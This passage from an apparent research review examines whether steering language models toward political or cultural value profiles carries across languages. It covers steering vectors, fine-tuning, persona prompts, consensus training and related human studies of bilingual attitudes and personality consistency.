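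English-only training also had a side effect in the other languages. This table shows the percentage of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed.

| Language | Six untrained models | Four trained models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 96.3 |
| German | 95.5 | 89.7 |
| Spanish | 97.8 | 87.0 |
| French | 98.1 | 86.5 |
| Italian | 97.8 | 90.7 |

Weeber and colleagues say that training had a minimal effect on the share of valid answers, but that share fell by more than ten percentage points in French and Spanish. Some of the difference may come from comparing different sets of models. The trained models may also have replied in English to questions in other languages, or refused more often. A developer who checks only the stance of the valid answers would miss either change.

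All five languages are European and have plenty of training data, and the models were always trained in English and tested in the others. Weeber and colleagues note that English may act as a model's "first language" and dominate the rest. Training in Italian might change the English answers less.

Later training in one language can also undo values in others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examines models already trained for compassion. Fine-tuning such a model on English examples of general helpfulness lowered its score on a moral-reasoning benchmark from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese. The benchmark has only 84 non-English items, spread over many languages, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Fine-tuning on English programming examples did not cause such losses.

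### An English steering vector in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether an English steering vector works in other languages. They started with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. For each of the model's attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of text using only that head's output. The best classifier was right 90% of the time.

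They then chose the 256 heads with the most informative outputs, a quarter of the total. For each head, they computed a difference-of-averages vector $v$ of length 1 that points from conservative to liberal.

While the model answers, the method adds $\alpha\,\sigma\,v$ to the head's output, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $v$ and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Reversing $v$ steers the model toward conservative answers.

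At a strength of 25, the steering vectors moved English answers in the intended direction under all 11 instruction wordings. The same vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues plot these shifts but do not state their size, so it is hard to judge how much weaker the effect is outside English.

They do report how many answers were unusable under steering. The next table shows the average number out of 62, by steering direction and strength.

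| Language | Unsteered | Conservative, 20 | Conservative, 25 | Conservative, 30 | Liberal, 20 | Liberal, 25 | Liberal, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 37.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 10.3 |

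In Turkish, liberal steering at strength 25 made more than half of the answers unusable. The model's position is then calculated from fewer than 30 propositions, so part of the apparent shift could come from which propositions dropped out. Conservative steering at the same strength left almost every Turkish answer usable, but in Romanian it did more damage than liberal steering. Testing a vector in only one direction, or only in English, would have missed these failures.

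The labels "liberal" and "conservative" come from the paper's table, which numbers the directions 1 and 0. The captions in its appendix identify the directions by their position in each figure, not by number, so readers can't use them to check whether the labels are swapped.

The strength of the intervention probably contributes to the damage. By the formula, a strength of 25 moves each of the 256 outputs by 25 standard deviations, far beyond what the head normally produces. English answers stayed usable at this strength, perhaps because the model has seen so much English. Official support for a language doesn't reliably predict whether answers in it will stay usable. Llama 3.1 officially supports French and not Slovenian, yet Slovenian answers stayed usable in all but one of the six settings.

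The language a vector comes from can also affect how well it works. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm, which are styles rather than values. Vectors from other languages raised the average rate of the intended style from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gain in a given language depended on which language supplied the vector, an effect that tests using only English vectors can't detect.

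### Aligning languages before steering

A vector built in English may point in a somewhat wrong direction for another language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the direction that represents the helpful assistant persona in Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages and compared each result with the English one. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.378 to 0.911 and was related to how much data exists in each language.

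If a value behaved like the assistant persona, an English steering vector would have 38% of its length along the other language's own direction for that value in the worst case, and 91% in the best. But political and moral profiles differ from an assistant persona, so the figures for values may differ too.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, try to correct such a mismatch before they steer. Their method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, takes the model's activations for political statements in each language and rotates them to match the activations for English. If $H_l$ holds the activations for language $l$ and $H_{\text{en}}$ those for English, the usual way to find such a rotation is

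$$W_l = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert H_l W - H_{\text{en}} \rVert$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so it preserves the relations among statements within each language. The method then subtracts the politically slanted activations from the neutral ones and averages the differences over all languages to get one shared steering vector.

It also adjusts the strength of steering at each step of the answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th of $K$ possible next tokens, the model's uncertainty and the steering strength are

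$$u = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad \gamma = \gamma_{\max}(1 - u)$$

The method steers at full strength when the model is certain of the next token ($u = 0$) and not at all when the model gives every token equal probability ($u = 1$). The aim is to correct strong leanings and leave balanced answers alone. But a model can be certain of the next token for reasons unrelated to politics. The second half of a long word is nearly certain in any text, so the method steers strongly there, while it steers less where the model gives "agree" and "disagree" similar probabilities. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that certainty about the next token may not reflect certainty about politics.

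The final formula, as printed, subtracts the steering vector from the activations, but a vector pointing from slanted to neutral should be added. This is presumably a notation error, since the results moved toward neutral.

The paper gives the number of languages as 33 but reports average scores for 32. Scores range from −10 (left-wing and libertarian) to 10 (right-wing and authoritarian). Steering moved the average score from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu, from −1.10 to −0.37 in English and from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese. The gap between Zulu and Portuguese, the two languages with the most distant scores, shrank from 5.1 points to 1.7.

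That apparently large gain in consistency could simply reflect smaller scores, since every language's score fell to between 31% and 44% of its original size. Shrinking all scores to about a third also shrinks the gaps between them to about a third, even if the languages still differ just as much relative to the leaning that is left. Showing that alignment itself helped requires a comparison with steering without alignment. Nadeem and colleagues report that the aligned method did better, most clearly in Asian languages, where steering without alignment lost much of its effect. They present this comparison only in charts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

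A move toward neutral also doesn't necessarily show that steering worked as intended. Debevc and colleagues point out that in their design, answering at random or always picking the first option averages out to the centre of the Political Compass, so a central score need not mean moderate views. A vector that disrupted the model's political judgment could have a similar effect on this kind of test. Nadeem and colleagues checked answer quality, but they scored length, coherence and variety of words, which wouldn't reveal arbitrary opinions.

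The method removes a stance but doesn't add one, which is the larger limitation for someone who wants a model to keep a value profile. The researchers steered only two models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Because they aligned everything to English, some of English's political leaning may carry over to the other languages.

### Steering toward chosen values

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real value profile in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. They steered four models toward 12 "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas based on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it for personal or short-term gain. Reviewers filtered these, leaving 14,400 in Chinese, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

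The steering vectors are again differences between average activations for the two kinds of option. The method adds them only at the layers where the two averages are furthest apart, and only when the activations already point sufficiently toward the value, so that answers to unrelated questions don't change. Vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas raised agreement with the values in all five other languages, so transfer doesn't depend on starting from English.

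The table shows agreement with the value-based option (out of 100) before steering, and how much it changed afterwards, in the four languages of the main experiment.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
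| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

The gains were largest where the model had agreed least by default. Mistral's four scores spanned 28 points before steering and 10 after, mainly because the Chinese score rose. Steering that affects languages unequally can therefore make the final answers more consistent.

This is still an easy test, because the models already favoured the chosen values and the alternative was usually the selfish option. A vector for "do what society approves of" might raise all 12 scores without representing any one value. Steering toward a position that a model normally rejects, such as opposition to euthanasia in a model that accepts it, would show more about whether a profile holds in other languages.

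### Larger models and languages with less data

Qwen2.5 32B was the largest model in that experiment and responded least to steering, with an average gain of 1.3 points compared with 5.9 across all four models. It had at least eight points left to gain in every language, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small gain. One model isn't enough evidence that size is the reason, especially since Qwen2.5 32B also belongs to an older generation than Qwen3 8B.

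Results are more favourable for large models steered with prompts. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) steered models to the left or right by placing example questions with politically slanted answers in the user's prompt. They tested models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B in English, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French and German. The newer and larger models followed the examples reliably, while small and older ones did so weakly or erratically. The researchers report "subtle yet notable shifts" in the effect of steering between languages.

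Repeating an experiment in six languages shows that steering works in each of them, but a developer who writes the profile only in English needs to know whether it also steers answers to questions in the other five. The training and vector experiments test this directly, though mostly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

There is even less evidence on steering toward chosen values in languages with little training data. Nadeem and colleagues' results include Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga and Amharic, but only for steering toward neutrality. The experiments that steered toward a political side or a chosen set of values used mostly European languages, plus Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Yoo and colleagues' result is a reason to expect weaker transfer to languages with less data. The Turkish and Romanian failures suggest that developers should count unusable answers in low-data languages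 before measuring a model's politics.

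## Does the language of a question change the values a persona expresses?

Suppose a tester tells a model to answer as a Japanese respondent, then asks in English and again in Japanese whether divorce can be justified. The persona stays the same, but asking in Japanese gives the model another cue to answer as a Japanese person, while asking in English may pull the answer toward American or British views. The answers may also differ because the model understands one language better. Steering in English often changed answers in other languages too, but those profiles described political sides or general values. When a profile names a country, the language of the question also suggests a country.

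### Adding a country's language to a country persona

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries where the survey used a single language. The models estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 questions. Some prompts told the model to pretend to be from the country. Each prompt was written entirely in English or entirely in the country's language.

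The score measures how close the estimates are to the real percentages:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $N_q$ is the number of answer options, and $W_q$ is how many steps along the scale the predicted answers must move, on average, to match the real ones. Suppose people split evenly between the first two of four options, but the model predicts that everyone picks the first. Half the answers must move one step, so $W_q$ = 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. Even a poor prediction scores well, so small differences matter. The table gives average scores for the eight models, multiplied by 100.

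| Country | English, no persona | Country's language, no persona | English, persona | Country's language, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 81.2 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Germany | 84.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| Japan | 84.2 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Vietnam | 80.9 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
| Argentina | 86.0 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Brazil | 85.4 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| South Korea | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
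| Uruguay | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Chile | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.4 |

Adding the language to the persona raised the average score in all nine of these countries. In Russia, the tenth country, the combination also scored higher than the language alone.

Naming the country in a persona barely reduced the effect of the question's language. Across the nine countries, the language added 1.3 points with a persona and 1.5 without one. It would have added little if the persona had fully determined whose views the model gave. On a four-option question, the Japanese persona's estimates were about 0.44 steps from the real answers when the question was in English and 0.38 when it was in Japanese.

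Using the country's language removed 12% to 14% of the persona's remaining error in China, Germany, Japan and Vietnam, but only about 3% in South Korea, Chile and Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may lead a model toward the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. This could explain the small reductions in Chile and Uruguay, but not why Korean helped less than German, which several countries share.

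With a persona, GPT-5, the strongest model, gained little in most countries from switching from English to the country's language. Its score rose by 2.4 points in Japan and 2.1 in Vietnam, barely changed in China and Germany, and fell slightly in Brazil, Argentina and Chile. Very small models could also do worse in the country's language. The Chinese persona in Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 72.1 in English and 70.2 in Chinese, probably because the model handles Chinese poorly, while the 72-billion-parameter version rose from 83.2 to 86.3.

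The questions in each language came from the survey's own questionnaires, so the prompts used the same wording that respondents had seen. Some of the gain may come from that wording rather than from the language as a sign of nationality.

A second large study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), found no such benefit when it put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Telling a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective brought its answers closer to that culture's values than switching language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. All the models stayed close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models often give English-centred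 answers in other languages, and that stating the cultural context makes the answers more local.

The studies may disagree partly because they collected answers differently. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn had each model pick one option, which can stay the same when the underlying probabilities shift a little, while Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which can show a small shift. On World Values Survey questions, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found signs that using the persona's language helps models adopt a Chinese or American persona.

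### When the language and the persona don't match

Testing a persona only in its own language cannot show what happens when the two conflict. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested 12 Saudi and 12 American personas in both English and Arabic. It used JEV, an unusual model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text, and a questionnaire that measures six cultural dimensions developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power).

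Asseri and Asseri compared the gap between JEV's Saudi and American personas with the gap between the two countries' published scores. If $d$ is the list of differences between the personas on the six dimensions and $h$ is the list of published differences, the share of the published gap that the personas cover is

$$s = \frac{d \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The share was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic. On individualism, for example, the Saudi personas scored 74 points below the American ones in English and 54 points below in Arabic. In English, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones that an organisation's rules should never be broken, but in Arabic the two groups answered alike.

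The language therefore weakened the contrast between the personas. The share does not show whether the Saudi personas became more American, the American ones more Saudi, or both. Without a persona, JEV's answers in Arabic were still much closer to its American personas' answers than to its Saudi personas' answers, so Arabic alone did not have the same effect as an instruction to be Saudi.

Asseri and Asseri also tested an English persona description with Arabic questions, and an Arabic description with English questions. The gap was smaller mainly when the questions were in Arabic, so writing the persona in English would not have restored it. The developer says that JEV is trained mainly on English and is less accurate in other languages, so the gap could also have shrunk because JEV responds more weakly to everything in Arabic. The published scores are only a rough guide to the right answer,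 since they come from different people, periods and versions of the survey. In both languages, JEV's personas missed the full pattern of differences by about 60% of its size.

### Native speakers in English and answers in the language

Instead of prompting a model in Korean, developers sometimes give it a persona by telling it in English that it is a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether such personas give the same results as asking in the language itself. They took 600 requests for advice about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language forum. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered them in two ways for each of 12 languages. In one, the model read and answered the question in the target language, then translated its answer into English. In the other, it read the original English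 question and answered in English as a native speaker of that language.

The models also chose which course of action was best in each case: confronting the other person, disengaging by reducing contact, or redirecting the problem, for example by reframing it or finding a mediator. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each option.

| Action | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | Target language |
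|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Disengage | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Redirect | 52.0 | 53.4 | 57.6 |

The persona moved the choices in the same direction as the language did, but it reproduced only about a third of the fall in confrontation and a quarter of the rise in redirection. It also kept some of the differences between languages, since languages with more confrontation in their own answers often had more under the persona too.

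The written advice differed as well. The personas used more words associated with friendliness and support, but their advice was less concrete, paid less attention to the other person's feelings and helped less with planning what to do. In one example, a user's boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5's reply in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, while the Korean-speaker persona told him to take responsibility.

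In a smaller test with 100 questions and two models, Won and Hu then reworded the persona to describe someone who "grew up using" or "currently uses" the language. Of 17 measures of style, 14 differed from the target-language answers in the same direction under all three wordings, and the other three had shown no significant difference. With every persona wording, the models gave less practical guidance and chose confrontation more often than they did in the target language. The general contrast is therefore fairly robust, but the sizes of the differences changed with the wording, so a single persona prompt is a poor measure of how large it is.

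Translation is another possible cause, because only the target-language answers involved it. The results kept their direction when Won and Hu used only the most accurately translated questions, but this didn't check the translation of the answers. They also didn't consult native speakers, so the study can't show which method is closer to what real Koreans would say. A Korean may well write differently in English than in Korean.

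### Training a model on its own consensus

If an explicit persona should determine the answer, a developer can try to train away the effect of the question's language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) propose a method for this, C-3PO, in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. Their example is a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They test the method on such questions about everyday culture, not on value surveys, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.

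The method turns a model's own answers into training data:

1. The model answers the same multiple-choice question in all eight languages.
2. The answer that the most languages agree on becomes the consensus. At least two languages must choose it, and there must be no tie.
3. For a language that gave a different answer, the consensus becomes the preferred answer and the model's own answer the rejected one. For a language that agreed or gave no valid answer, the rejected answer is a random other option.
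4. The model is fine-tuned on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, with all eight versions of a question in the same batch.

The method also drops some questions so that languages that often disagree with the consensus aren't overrepresented in the training data. Nobody has to decide which answer is correct, and English has no special role in the vote.

Resck and colleagues measured hard consistency, which is the share of questions that get the same answer in all eight languages, and the average agreement between pairs of languages. If only seven languages agree on a question, it fails the first measure but scores 75% on the second, because 21 of the 28 pairs match. A model that always picks the same option scores well on both measures, so the main score is a form of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It counts every invalid answer as a disagreement. Scores for personas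 and steering vectors are averages over eight nationalities.

| Model and languages | No method | Steering vector | Persona prompt | C-3PO | C-3PO with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, all | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, less data | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, less data | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
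| Gemma 2 27B, all | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, less data | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The rows marked "less data" cover Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek, which are rarer on the web than the other three languages.

Persona prompts stating a user's nationality raised consistency across languages by only 0.02 to 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 79 underlying questions. An Indonesian persona made Llama slightly less consistent than no persona. Steering vectors, built from the difference between activations with and without the persona prompt, had almost no effect on consistency.

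C-3PO raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.10 across all eight languages. It also helped in the languages with less data, but didn't always narrow their gap with the others. The gap fell from 0.06 to less than 0.01 in Gemma, but grew from 0.19 to 0.22 in Qwen. Although the training used only multiple-choice questions, consistency also improved when the models answered freely.

Higher consistency across languages did not make the answers fit the persona better. With persona prompts alone, Qwen chose the answer associated with the persona's country 42% of the time, Llama 50% and Gemma 58%. After C-3PO, these figures were 43%, 43% and 56%, so Llama matched the persona less often even though its answers agreed more across languages.

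Resck and colleagues also looked for the source of the language effect by reading each model's most likely answer at every layer. Answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language became more common in the later layers, around the layer where Llama's final answer settled. This supports the idea that language acts as an instruction, although they note that they would need to intervene in those layers to show causation.

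The best method depends on the developer's goal. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, studied factual questions with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of a person with dual citizenship. The study aimed to make Gemma 3 12B answer in English as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Telling the model to take the perspective of speakers of the target language was the strongest method overall and improved the match in eight of nine comparisons. Preference training improved the match in all nine by one measure, but Manev judged its gains narrower and less transferable. A persona suits this task because it specifies whose answers to match. It is less suited to C-3PO's task of making answers agree across eight languages, since the model can still interpret the same persona differently in each.

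### Does a consensus erase real differences?

A consensus answer can override an answer that was right for its language. If a model names the same dish as a typical breakfast in three languages, and its answers in the other five are split among other dishes, the first dish becomes the target for all eight. A user in Tehran who writes in Persian and gives no nationality may then get that dish instead of one that suits Iran.

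Resck and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They defend consistency only where the user's identity is explicit, and say that adapting to the language is often appropriate otherwise. They also warn that someone could use the same training to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend limiting this training to cases where a persona defines the expected culture, and checking which countries the model's answers favour before release.

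Their own check is partly reassuring. The consensus answers favoured the United States more than the original answers did, by up to 4.1 percentage points, but no country's share of the trained models' answers changed by more than 1.2 points. However, a country's total share can stay the same even if its answers become rarer in its own language and more common in others. Llama's accuracy on cultural questions about specific countries also fell, from 69.8% to 62.0% for countries in the training data and from 62.2% to 56.7% for others. A version of the method with a softer consensus recovered most of this loss.

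The recommendation is also hard to apply after training, because the trained models became more consistent even without a persona, and Resck and colleagues say adaptation is often appropriate in that case. A developer who follows their advice would have to use the trained version only for users who have stated an identity.

### People also answer differently in different languages

Bilingual people sometimes answer the same question differently in each language. Pérez and Tavits (2019), in *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, randomly assigned Estonian–Russian bilinguals to be interviewed in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, expressed more support for gender equality. Random assignment matters because people who choose different interview languages may already hold different views. *Personalization, Personas, and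 Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with people interviewed in the same language and country, which is a more realistic target than a national average. But where respondents chose their language, that target also reflects differences between the groups who speak each language.

Psychologists use the term cultural frame switching for the way people with two cultures respond to cues from either. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong and colleagues (2000) showed Hong Kong students pictures of Chinese or American symbols, then asked why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Students who had seen Chinese symbols gave more weight to the group's influence. Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002) found a similar effect of language in *Language and the Bicultural Self*. Chinese-born students in Canada agreed more with Chinese cultural views when they answered in Chinese than in English.

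A language can also change moral judgements without bringing in another culture's values. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a train. In the first experiment, 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. The effect appeared both for Spanish speakers using English and for English speakers using Spanish, so it does not depend on the foreign language's culture. Language made little difference when the participant only had to flip a switch to divert the train.

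A later study, *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa et al., 2017), found that using a foreign language weakened people's aversion to causing harm but did not make them care more about saving the greater number. Čavar and Tytus (2018) found no such effect among Croatian speakers who lived in Germany and spoke German very well, so the effect may not occur with a second language that people use in daily life.

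These studies make it doubtful that a bilingual persona should give the same answers in both languages. A Japanese persona who speaks English as a foreign language could reasonably be more willing to push the man when asked in English. A shift toward American views on every subject would be a different effect, and the foreign-language experiments do not support it. If the persona speaks only Japanese, the English question is the researcher's translation, so the answer should stay the same.

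## Does inconsistency show shallow steering or sensitivity to context?

Bilingual people sometimes answer the same moral question differently in their two languages, so a steered model that does so has not necessarily lost its profile. The same is true when its answers differ between wordings or topics. The steering may have changed only how the model responds to certain cues, so that it returns to its default when the cues change. Or the model may be applying the same values throughout to questions that call for different answers. Both can be true of one model, which might follow its profile on whether euthanasia is moral but fall back on its default when asked about the law.

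### Steering as a surface effect

An instruction to put tradition first can change a model's answers without giving it a general outlook. The model may only link the word "tradition" with certain answers to familiar questions, such as "euthanasia is wrong" or "children should obey their parents". The link would then weaken when a user asks a less familiar question or rewords a familiar one, and the model would answer much as it would have without the instruction. On this reading, an answer that changes with the topic or wording shows where the steering stops working.

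Some evidence for this comes from models' internal activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. A model playing Darwin, for example, will say that light travels through an invisible ether. To test whether the model also represented such claims as true, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. They scaled the results so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

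Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on these scores. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers written in character had a similar result. The model identified as the character 98% of the time, but the scores for the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards the score for true statements. When the researchers replied that many experts disagreed, the model stood by such a belief 14% of the time. When asked a related question, it reasoned from the belief 35% of the time.

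A more intensive method also trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. After this training, Llama defended the beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, and their scores rose by 0.12. The depth of the steering therefore depends on the method.

These were beliefs about facts, and a model may need its modern knowledge to work out what Darwin could not have known. A model can also play a role consistently without changing what it represents as true. The weak defence under challenge is better evidence of shallow steering than the probe scores are, because it shows the model failing to maintain the role when the conversation changes.

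### People vary in stable ways

The second reading draws on research into human personality. Psychologists long looked for personality in behaviour that stays the same across situations, but they kept finding that someone who is more conscientious than others in one situation is often not in the next. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that much of this variation is part of personality, and that each person has stable if-then patterns of behaviour. For example, one child lashes out when an adult scolds her but is calm when a peer approaches her in a friendly way, while another child may do the reverse.

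Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the children behaved in five situations: when another child teased them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with the other children's in the same situation, which removed differences that everyone shares, such as being angrier after teasing than after praise. Each child's pattern on one set of occasions correlated with their pattern on another set, at an average of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly and helpful talk. These correlations would be near zero if the remaining differences were noise.

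A child's average over all five situations would hide these patterns. Two children can be equally aggressive on average even if one is aggressive only towards adults and the other only towards children. A study of 63 college students suggests that people's own sense of being consistent may depend on such patterns. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious did not behave more uniformly across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns were much more stable.

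Adults' survey answers show something similar. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, roughly four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. Stable differences made up 61% of the variance in these deviations, and the rest was noise. Only 6 of the 61 percentage points came from people who generally answered higher or lower than others, while the other 55 were specific to particular questions.

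A person who puts tradition first might firmly reject euthanasia but only weakly support banning it, and might give the same answers a month later. A model that was equally firm on both questions would look more consistent but would imitate this person less accurately.

### The same six ratings

A single consistency score can't distinguish the two readings. Suppose a tester tells a model to put tradition first and asks it to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether euthanasia should be legal and whether it is morally acceptable. The tester uses three wordings of each question. Here are two invented sets of results:

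| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, legality | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Case A, morality | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Case B, legality | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Case B, morality | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Both cases contain the same six numbers, so any score that pools them will be the same. The standard deviation, for example, is 1.57 in both. What differs is where the variation comes from. If $x_{qw}$ is the rating for question $q$ in wording $w$, $\bar{x}_q$ is the average for that question and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all six ratings, then the share of the variance that lies between the questions is

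$$\frac{\sum_q 3\,(\bar{x}_q - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{q,w} (x_{qw} - \bar{x})^2}$$

In case A, the averages are 5.33 for legality and 2.33 for morality, and the share is 13.5 / 14.83, or 91%. In case B, they are 4.33 and 3.33, and the share is 1.5 / 14.83, or 10%.

If the two questions use matching wordings, such as "Do you think that..." and "In your view...", the tester can also divide the remaining variance. In case B, 70% of the total comes from the wording, because both questions get a 5 in the first wording and a 2 in the second. The last 20% comes from particular combinations of question and wording. The model in case B therefore seems to respond to phrasing, while the model in case A seems to separate morality from law.

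But case A could also come from a model that ignored its instruction. If its default ratings are also 5, 5, 6 and 2, 2, 3, the pattern has nothing to do with tradition. *Measure what Matters* (2025) has a similar problem. It used situational judgment tests, in which a model playing a persona chooses how to act in a described situation. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in the answers and the persona for about 4%. All the personas may have reacted to the scenarios in the same way, so the scenario's large share doesn't show that they were sensitive to context. An if-then pattern would appear in the interaction between persona and scenario, which the analysis did not separate from the remaining variation. A tester should therefore use steering effects instead of raw ratings, much as Mischel and Shoda compared each child with the others.

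Four further questions help to tell the readings apart:

| Question | If steering is shallow | If the model is sensitive to context |
|---|---|---|
| Does the difference between the questions recur across wordings? | Often not | Yes |
| Does it follow from the profile, or match people who hold it? | Only by accident | Yes |
| Do departures from the profile point back to the default? | Yes | Not in general |
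| Does a fuller profile remove them? | Mostly not | Yes, where the first profile left the answer open |

### Does the difference recur?

Three wordings are too few for the first test. If chance alone had assigned the six ratings to the two questions, the three highest would have gone to the same question one time in ten. With $n$ wordings of each question and no ties, the probability of such a clean split is

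$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

which falls to 1 in 126 with five wordings.

Moore and colleagues asked several questions on each topic, with five wordings of each question. Their data could be used to test whether differences between a model's default answers to two questions survive rewording, but they scored consistency across rewordings separately from consistency across questions on a topic. Zhou and colleagues tested something related in steered models and found that differences between personas carried over only partly to a new prompt. Testing whether steering creates a difference between answers to two questions that survives rewording is still a proposal.

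A recurring difference may also come from a keyword. Suppose the model links the word "legal" with personal freedom. All three wordings of the legality question will probably contain "legal" or "law", so the model will give the same permissive answer each time and produce case A. The tester could instead ask whether a doctor who ends a patient's life on request should go to prison. If the model says yes, the keyword probably caused the earlier permissive answers.

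Stereotypes are harder to rule out because they don't depend on one word. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) found that, in three models, a persona's religion had a large effect on its score for tradition. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average was 2.5 for non-religious personas and 4.3 for Orthodox Christians. This difference might well recur in any wording, but Lee and colleagues warn that the models may only be reproducing a stereotype.

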